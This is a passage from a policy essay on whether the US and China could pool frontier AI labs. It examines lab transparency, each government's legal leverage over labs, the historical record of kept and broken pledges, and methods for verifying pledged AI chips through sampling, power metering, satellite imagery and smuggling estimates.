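Other scholars are more cautious about access. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that the two countries might in future share some testing practices and safety information about military AI, as limited two-way transparency. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western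 authors, discusses three complementary ways of checking AI commitments, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

A Chinese government asked to open all its data centres would probably worry that a full count of its chips would show Washington how far behind it was and where its shortages were. Britain had the same problem with its empty cupboard. A state can reasonably fear this even if it isn't cheating. A country that is behind may also rely on its rival overestimating it.

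American export controls give China a second reason to hide chips. Inspectors in Chinese data centres could find chips that had arrived despite the controls, and Washington could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers and close the route. American proposals give China some grounds to suspect this would happen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators might one day inspect data centres, partly to show that nobody had diverted or smuggled advanced chips. If China pledged every chip it had and told the truth, it might give Washington evidence for the next round of controls. An undeclared reserve would therefore be weak evidence that China was planning a secret AGI programme, but it would still break the pledge.

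### Pooling among allies only

Some people conclude that only allied democracies should pool their labs. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, calls a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals have worked together on the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, but those are mainly scientific projects with few military implications. Frontier AI, by contrast, is arguably a vital strategic asset. Belfield also considers the risks of espionage and model theft very high.

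He prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. His closest precedent is the US-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' level of access depended on how much they paid. The allies could help pay costs that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also control essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A project run by several democratic governments would be harder for any one of them to misuse, and more people would accept it as legitimate.

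Belfield ranks this allied project against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement. They omit the US-China project he rejects, so they don't show whether adding China would make a joint project more or less peaceful. His plan still ends with a phase of agreements with adversaries.

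His objections would also apply to a completely transparent China, because a partner that hides nothing can still steal a model. He objects to sharing with a rival, whereas the argument from unequal openness is about whether partners can check what a rival has kept. An allied project would avoid most of the problem of sharing. Checking would be easier too, but Britain's behaviour between the wars suggests that allies would not show each other everything.

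### What outsiders can see of the labs

The case against equal terms assumes that American labs are easier to see into than Chinese ones. One test of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies scored for the first time.

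The scores below are from AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. Some companies submitted a report about themselves, and the researchers wrote one for each of the rest, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains.

| Company | Home country | Model assessed | Score out of 100 | Submitted its own report? |
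|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 4 | 46 | No |
| Google | United States | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | o3 | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | No |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | 26 | No |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | No |

The four American companies in the table average 38 and the two Chinese companies 29. The difference is real but not large, and DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Meta. Mistral, which is based in a democracy, scored lower than either Chinese company. The average across all 13 companies was 40, a significant decline from the previous year according to Stanford University (2025), though the researchers had also changed the indicators and made several stricter. The models are now old, and companies may have changed their practices since.

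Chinese labs are often more open about the models themselves. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, while Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 are closed. DeepSeek has also published detailed technical papers, and in the one on its V3 model it said it had used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A partner can learn a lot about a model from its weights and a paper like this. But DeepSeek did not say in the paper how many other chips it had, and a lab that publishes weights may still have a better model that it has kept to itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* makes the more general point that openness does not guarantee transparency.

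Partners checking a full pledge would care most about chips, and the public record on them is poor in all three places. Energy use would be a good clue to how much computing a company does, but Stanford HAI lists ten companies that disclose none of the key environmental information, including energy use. The list includes every company in the table except Meta.

Outsiders can learn more about companies' finances in the United States. Listed companies there must publish audited accounts and describe their main risks, so investors can see roughly how much Alphabet spends on equipment. But the difference is as much between listed and unlisted companies as between countries. Alibaba, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, also publishes accounts, while outsiders learned who had invested in DeepSeek's latest round from a breakdown obtained by a news organisation. Accounts are also of limited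 use for finding chips, since they give total spending and not the location of each data centre.

Disclosure laws could fill some of the gaps, but a foreign partner would need them to last. In 2024, as Belfield describes, US companies had to tell their government about frontier training runs, large data centres, security measures and safety test results. Because the reports went to the US government, they would not have directly helped a Chinese partner. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation for regulators. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, but has few rules for models a company keeps for its own use.

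Ties to the state are the hardest to see in China. Company records may show that a state fund owns shares, but not what party officials have told the founder in private. American labs have government ties too, some of them classified, but journalists, courts and congressional committees can expose parts of those ties without the government's permission, and former employees often talk.

American society is therefore much easier to observe than American labs are. A Chinese official looking for an undeclared data centre in Texas could start with local newspapers and planning records, while an American looking for one in Inner Mongolia would depend much more on satellites and spies. But if an American lab were hiding a better model on servers that everybody knew about, newspapers and company accounts would probably not reveal it.

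## The view that open states may not deliver

Even if a partner could see everything inside an American lab, it would still depend on the US government to hand the lab over. People who worry most about open states think a joint project is most likely to fail at the handover. A president can sign a pledge, but Congress can refuse to fund it, a court can block it, shareholders can refuse to sell, and the next president can withdraw it. Each could do so openly, using ordinary legal rights.

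A treaty would bind later presidents somewhat more firmly. But it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which would be hard to get for a project that includes China. A president would therefore probably make the promise alone, and a successor could also end it alone.

An official US-China channel on AI, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed after the change of president, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis. The Center mainly blames the staffing, because the diplomats and White House generalists who ran the channel had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. It thinks neither government yet has a body with both. The US agency that knows most about testing these models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test them only because the labs have agreed.

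### What Washington can make a lab do

The US government could buy a lab, or hire one, as Forethought suggests. Either would require Congress to provide the money and the owners to agree, and a hired lab can still decline later contracts.

The US government might also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes two of these powers. The president can make companies accept contracts that are needed for national defence, and can control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. If the government used the second power to claim most of the country's AI chips, private labs could no longer do frontier training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse says that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested,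 especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

That analysis concerns a purely American project. For a joint one, the government would have to argue that giving China access to an American lab promotes national defence. Ending a dangerous race might promote it, but many judges and members of Congress would probably disagree.

Seizing a lab would be harder still. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this without Congress. Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, which for a leading lab would normally be close to its market value. The staff could also resign after the seizure.

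The clearest recent test of the US government's power over a lab came in June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) states that the requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the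 letter.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Access returned on 1 July.

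The department's legal authority for the order was uncertain. It relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on rules restricting exports to foreign military intelligence. But it had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it might not have had that authority already. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

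The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department had often sent similar private letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. Anthropic considered the reported weaknesses minor and shared by other companies' models, but it announced the shutdown on the day of the order. An administration can therefore make a lab stop offering a model in less than a day, on disputed authority and without asking Congress.

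To fulfil a full pledge, a government would need the power to hand over the labs as well as the power to stop rival efforts. The June order is evidence only of the power to stop rival efforts. Lutnick's letter did not transfer any weights to the government, oblige Anthropic's engineers to work for anyone else, or forbid Anthropic to train new models.

The same export powers could be used against a joint project. If giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export, every Chinese engineer in the project would need a licence or an exemption. A later Commerce Secretary could cancel any exemptions with a letter.

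### What Beijing can make a lab do

The Chinese government has more ways to influence a company. Company law requires firms to provide what party organisations need for their activities, and many technology firms have a party committee. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. State investors also own shares in some labs, and a small stake in an internet company has sometimes come with a board seat. The courts are unlikely to overrule the party leadership, and voters cannot replace it in an election.

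None of these is a procedure for handing a company over to a foreign partner. A party committee can pass on an instruction and report on how managers respond, but it can't write down what a researcher has learned from failed experiments. A shareholding also doesn't necessarily bring control, as DeepSeek's partnership structure shows.

Companies usually comply when Beijing tells them to stop something. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before the planned date, and Ant later restructured itself. But Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed in New York in June 2021 although the internet regulator had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year and received a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

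The Didi case suggests that a Chinese company can defy an informal request but will probably be punished severely for it. However, both cases, like the Anthropic order, were about stopping a company from doing something rather than making it give its best technology to foreigners.

Officials can also undermine an order. After China began a national campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They changed their behaviour only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A city proud of its AI lab might protect it in the same way.

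Beijing might also hesitate to give the order, because founders would have less reason to trust the 2025 law protecting private business if the government then gave their companies to an international project.

### What China bought under the Phase One deal

Past pledges are a better test than legal powers, because they show what governments did when a promise became inconvenient. In the Phase One trade deal, signed in January 2020, China promised that over two years its purchases of certain US goods and services would exceed 2017 levels by at least $200 billion, for a total of $502.4 billion.

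Bown (2022) calculated in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* that China bought $288.8 billion of US exports, 57% of what it had committed to buy. That was $13.6 billion less than if it had repeated its 2017 purchases, so it bought none of the additional exports it had promised.

| Category | Share of target reached | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% | Soybeans recovered from the trade war but stayed more than 30% below target |
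| Cars | 39% | Carmakers had moved production for China out of the United States |
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 18% | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, then the pandemic |
| Services | 52% | Tourism and business travel fell by 90% in 2020 |
| Energy | 37% | The US industry had warned that it lacked the capacity to supply so much |

Beijing could not have prevented much of this shortfall. It could not have sent tourists to California during the pandemic in 2020, or bought gas that American companies were unable to ship. The targets were also set in dollars, so a fall in the oil price lowered China's total even when it bought the same number of barrels. Bown calls the targets unrealistic and sees some bad faith on both sides.

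Aircraft are a more revealing case, because China's largest airlines are state-owned and Beijing had more control over them than over tourists. Purchases still reached only 18% of the target. China cancelled orders in April 2020, and the Biden administration later complained that Chinese policy was holding back sales. Because the 737 MAX was grounded and few people were flying, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall was deliberate. But Beijing's power to give the airlines orders did not guarantee that it would meet the target.

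American officials could follow all this in the trade figures. By the end of June 2020, China had made only 54% of the purchases due by then. Officials knew about the shortfall early, but China never made it up.

### Fuel oil for North Korea

The United States made a simpler promise to North Korea in the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea would freeze its existing nuclear reactors and related plants in return for two reactors of a safer type. Until the first was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. KEDO, a US-led international consortium, bought most of the oil.

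KEDO's oil deliveries to North Korea were irregular for the first three years because it did not always have the money, according to testimony from Congress's audit office, *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* (Jones, 1999). By mid-July 1998, almost nine months into that year's schedule, KEDO had delivered 152,000 tons. At a Senate hearing, published as *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1998), Senator Craig Thomas put KEDO's debt at $47 million and a State Department official put it at $38 million. North Korea, meanwhile, had begun maintenance work at its closed plutonium plant and accused Washington of breaking its word.

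Thomas said that, as far as he could learn, Congress had provided all the money the president requested for oil. The administration had asked for too little. In 1995 the Secretary of State had told Congress to expect to pay $20 million to $30 million a year, assuming that other countries would pay the rest. By 1998 those countries had given $52 million in total, and the United States about $120 million. The administration could not deliver the oil it had promised North Korea at the low price it had promised Congress.

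That October, Congress dropped its threats to cut the funding and approved the full $35 million request for the next year, with conditions (Arms Control Association, *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*). Deliveries became more regular as contributions rose and oil prices fell, and totaled 1.9 million tons by July 1999.

North Korea complied at the sites that inspectors could see, but it also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. After the programme was disclosed, KEDO suspended oil deliveries from December 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Everyone knew how late the open state's deliveries were, but inspectors at the frozen plants could not have found the activity that the closed state hid.

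The United States did better with a smaller promise. In a later round of talks, it pledged 200,000 tons of fuel oil in return for North Korea disabling some of its nuclear plants, and it had delivered all of it by mid-December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The talks then stalled because the parties could not agree on how to verify North Korea's side of the deal.

### American money for the climate

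American promises are harder to defend in the case of the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The White House announced in 2014 that the United States "intends to contribute $3 billion" to the fund's first round. By 2018 it had paid $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Green Climate Fund* (2018). It had paid a second billion by December 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris pledged $3 billion more. The new pledge depended on Congress providing the money, according to Cyprus Mail's *US pledges $3 billion for Green Climate Fund at COP28* (2023).

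A week after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his Secretary of State sent the UN a note cancelling the $4 billion that the United States had pledged to the Green Climate Fund but not yet paid (Mathiesen, 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). No country had withdrawn a pledge to the fund before, according to Mersie (2025, *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*). The United States left the fund a year later (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026, *Treasury Announces the United States' Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*). It had pledged $6 billion in total and paid a third of it.

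The fund's current records don't show this shortfall. Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026) gives the American pledge for the first round as $2 billion, all of it paid, and leaves out the other $1 billion that was pledged but not delivered. A joint project would need to keep the original pledges on file, or a partner could improve its record by withdrawing whatever it had not delivered.

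Other democracies have done much better. In the second round, which did not include the United States, contributors provided $9.85 billion of the $9.87 billion they had pledged, in cash or promissory notes. The whole shortfall was Italy's, which provided only part of its contribution. Germany, Japan and Britain paid in full in both of the first two rounds. Russia also paid its small pledges, and China does not appear among the contributors, so we cannot judge from the fund's records whether party-states are more reliable.

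The weakness therefore seems to come more from American politics than from democracy itself. In many parliamentary systems, the government that makes a pledge normally controls the majority that approves the budget. An American president often doesn't, and the two American parties disagree about climate policy more sharply than parties in most of Europe do. They might not divide the same way over AI, but if the project shared American technology with China, the American pledge would be an obvious one for a new president to cancel.

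### Do democracies keep their promises more often?

Three cases are too few to show whether open states are generally less reliable. Political scientists have studied the question with larger samples, mostly of military alliances, because a war shows whether an ally does what it promised.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944, judged by what their treaties specifically required. Democracies broke their commitments less often than other states, while major powers and states whose circumstances had changed since they signed broke them more often. The United States and China are major powers, and AI is changing their circumstances quickly.

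A year later, Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They found in a statistical analysis that democracies were less reliable allies than other states. They argued that elections replace the people who made a promise with people who answer to different supporters, and the climate pledges fit this argument closely.

More recent work suggests that the type of government may have little effect on a state's reliability. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, argue that earlier studies did not properly account for how states develop, which affects both whether they become democracies and how they behave. When they included this process in their model, democratic allies were no more reliable than others. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*,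 conclude that reliability depends on the geopolitical situation and on opportunities to break a promise.

Another reason for caution is that democracies may keep more of their alliance promises because they choose them carefully. If so, we could learn little from their record about whether they would keep an unusually ambitious pledge that a president made in a crisis. I would not use any of these studies to predict which partner would default on a joint AI project.

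Studies of whether states keep promises to join an ally's war have conflicting results, and such a promise is very different from a pledge to share an AI lab.

The evidence on truthful reporting is clearer. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) compared governments' reported economic growth with changes in night-time light, which satellites measure and governments can hardly fake. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

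Governments exaggerated more where they had more reason to or faced weaker constraints. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption rather than figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade.

A partner should therefore be wary of a closed state's own count of the chips it has kept, but it can worry less about chips it can count itself. The 35% figure does not apply to chip counts, because it describes growth rates and because these governments wanted their economies to look bigger, whereas a state under a full pledge would want to understate its chips.

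### What carries over to AI labs

China's Phase One purchases depended on millions of buyers and on American sellers. Beijing could command a few Chinese labs much more easily, so the 57% probably understates what it could deliver in a pooling deal if it pledged only those labs. If it pledged everything that hundreds of Chinese firms have, the deal would be more like Phase One.

Oil and climate money were easier for Washington to provide than a lab would be. The government could buy oil from any supplier, and it needed only Congress's consent to pay the climate fund. It cannot buy another Google DeepMind if Alphabet refuses to sell. A lab would also involve far larger sums, and more people would have reason to sue. But a president who thought AI was an emergency would probably try much harder to deliver a lab than any president tried to deliver climate money.

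The oil and the climate money were also due over several years, which gave each new Congress and president a chance to stop paying. A single delivery of chips or weights would be less vulnerable, because a new president cannot take back weights once a partner has a copy, and chips in another country's data centre would be difficult to recover. Future models, yearly funding and continued access to staff would remain as vulnerable as the climate pledges were.

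European governments' payments to the climate fund suggest that they would keep paying their share of a joint project's costs, though those costs would be much greater than anything they have paid the fund.

An open state's failure to deliver is usually easier to see than a closed state's hidden reserve. If Congress rejected the budget or a judge blocked a transfer, China would learn of it from the news and could hold back its own contribution in response. That helps only if China still has something to hold back. If it had already sent its best weights, it could not get them back when the American ones failed to arrive.

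## Can pledged compute be counted?

Chips are easier to count than anything else a lab has, so verification should work best for pledges of compute. Partners would want to answer three questions, which need quite different evidence: whether the pledged chips exist and work, whether the joint project actually gets to use them, and whether the state has other chips it has not declared.

### Testing the chips on the list

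Suppose a state pledges 100,000 chips but keeps them in its own data centres, where the project will use them. Testing every chip would take a long time, so its partners test a random sample. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing or inferior, a check of n chips will find at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the chips are bad, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a good one, so the inspectors have a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding no bad chips in n checks.

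| Share missing or inferior | Number out of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, so 59 checks would also be enough to find a 5% shortfall among a million.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips, that their test always recognises a bad one, and that the checks are independent. The last assumption is easy to get wrong, because AI chips often sit in servers of eight. If a state has left 5% of its servers empty, and inspectors open eight servers and test all 64 slots, they have made only eight independent checks. Their chance of finding an empty server is 34%, rather than the 96% that 64 independent checks would give. Testing one chip in each of 59 servers would raise the chance to 95%.

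Chips also break, so one bad chip is not evidence of cheating. The contract would have to state an acceptable failure rate, and inspectors would need a larger sample to show that the true rate was above it.

Smugglers have already found ways to fool a count. Fortune (2026) reported that US prosecutors alleged a scheme to send servers made by Supermicro, an American company, to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone. Cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later fooled US Commerce Department auditors. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Gregory Allen cited an earlier investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied serial numbers onto other servers.

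Inspectors therefore need to arrive with little notice and test the chips rather than rely on their labels. Outsiders can already verify that some chips are genuine Nvidia products, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. But this check relies on security features inside the chip, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products. To check a Huawei chip this way, an American inspector would also have to trust Huawei's security features.

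A simpler test is to give the chip a calculation with a known answer and time it. The inspectors would have to cut the site's outside connections first, or a faster machine elsewhere could do the work. They would also need to make sure the chips stayed there after the inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, without any new technology.

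Most of these problems disappear if the state delivers the chips to the project's building. The project's engineers would then use every chip daily and would soon notice any that were fake or slow.

### Checking the electricity

A power meter gives a rough check on a whole site at once. Assume that each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and that cooling and other overheads add 20%. If all the chips are working hard at the same time, the site draws:

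100,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.2 = 168 megawatts

If the meter never goes above 120 megawatts, the site can be running only about 71,000 such chips at full load.

The result depends on the assumed power per chip. If the true figure is 1.5 kilowatts, a site drawing 168 megawatts has about 93,000 chips, not 100,000. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia suggests that the higher figure is realistic for some Chinese chips. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates that the computing equipment there uses 170 megawatts. That is about 1.5 kilowatts, before cooling, for each of the site's estimated 113,000 chips. But Epoch AI estimated the number of chips partly from the power capacity, so this does not independently confirm either figure.

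A state could also match the power use of missing chips by running older, less efficient ones, or heaters. A meter can therefore expose a site that uses too little power, but normal power use does not prove that the right chips are there. Metering works best alongside sampling, because it runs all the time and would show a large number of chips disappearing between inspections.

Neither check is much use if the contract counts chips without regard to their speed. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, which measure speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each worth about 2.5. A state that pledged 100,000 chips could therefore deliver either about 76,000 or about 250,000 H100-equivalents and pass an honest count in both cases.

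### Getting the use of the chips

A chip can pass every test and still contribute little to the project if its owner keeps using it. If the owner takes back 100,000 chips for six hours a day, the project has the equivalent of 75,000. The pledge should specify hours of use as well as the number of chips, and the project should keep its own record of the hours it receives.

Two states might also pledge the same chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and they have data centres in many countries. Suppose a French lab rents chips in Sweden from Microsoft. The US government could count them because an American company owns them, Sweden because they are on its territory, and France because its lab uses them. To prevent this, the partners could keep a single register that lists every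 chip once, with its owner, location and user.

Rented chips are especially uncertain for China because of a US rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) explained that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on shipping chips to China. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

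Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which is tiny for a frontier lab. A provider cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked data centres, because the rule adds their chips together. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

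So if China pledged compute that its labs rent in Malaysia, Washington could stop the project from receiving it. The joint project might need a licence even for its own data centres if Chinese companies used them. But the rule could also improve the record of who rents what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like the identity checks banks make on their customers. Data centres now have a strong reason to find out who their customers' parent companies are, and licence applications would give US officials some of this information, though China would not automatically see it.

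States may also want credit for chips they do not have yet. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The European Union plans several AI gigafactories, which are very large public-private computing centres. Until the chips are running, inspectors can check only permits, orders and construction.

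Another building at Horinger shows how much can change between plan and delivery. It can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 with about 76% of its racks full if it follows the pattern of the surrounding area. Epoch AI expects those 76,000 chips to add only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half an H100 per chip. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

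Late delivery also reduces the value of a pledge. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If this continues, a fixed number of H100-equivalents will equal about a sixth as large a share of quarterly sales in two years as it does today. Partners who want equal contributions should therefore credit each state for working chips on the date they become available.

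### Estimating what a state has left

To check a full pledge, partners need to know how many chips a state has in total. They can start with the large data centres visible from space. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this for Horinger.

They first identified the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images. From this they estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They then looked for signs that the other buildings were in use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" of moving fan blades. Finally, they used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

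Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. If China declared 40,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger when there were 130,000, both numbers would be consistent with what Epoch AI could see from outside. Inspectors on site could quickly find out which number was right, but only because Horinger's location is known.

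Most of Huawei's chips are outside Horinger. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that the company had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used about 11% of them by August. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to be as large. The remaining chips are probably spread over many smaller sites.

American sites are easier to measure. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI estimated the size of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio using satellite images, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. But an error of a few percent matters more in the United States. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. A hidden 5% of American compute would be more than a third as large as China's total. To rule out a reserve of the same size, Chinese inspectors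 would need a much more complete count of American compute than American inspectors would need of China's.

A partner can also estimate the total from supply chains, because few companies make AI chips or their parts. Huawei's output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory it could get at home in 2028, its production would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A partner can therefore set a rough upper limit on the number of chips China could make in secret, even without finding any of them.

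The number of foreign chips smuggled into China is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

Epoch AI made two estimates of smuggled compute and combined them. One started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege went missing outside China. Epoch AI discounted this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for smuggling nobody has detected, which gave about 530,000. The other estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each was likely to sell, and gave about 700,000.

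Estimates of the share of smuggling that goes undetected are close to guesses. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators have found about 25% of smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It says the evidence does not let it choose confidently between detection rates of 10% and 80%. A ChinaTalk analyst reached a fairly similar estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The similarity is less reassuring because both estimates draw on the same 2024 work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

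Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The range for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or 16 times the estimated capacity of Horinger. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Partners with only these estimates could not tell a full pledge from one that left out several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

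### Devices that monitor the chips

Inspectors could learn more if the chips or the equipment around them produced evidence. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared work happened as described and that it followed the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work in known data centres and in hidden ones.

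A state that wants to cheat will do so where verification is weakest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching it cheating in a known data centre and a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, it will build a hidden one. The chance of catching it is then about 20%, and better monitoring of known sites would not change that.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. Three rely on people, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The other three are technical:

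| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of each job | Current features are probably breakable, and replacing insecure chips would be very expensive |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare it with the declared job | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware and access to unencrypted data |
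| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared job to see whether the totals match | Measurements are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could go unnoticed |

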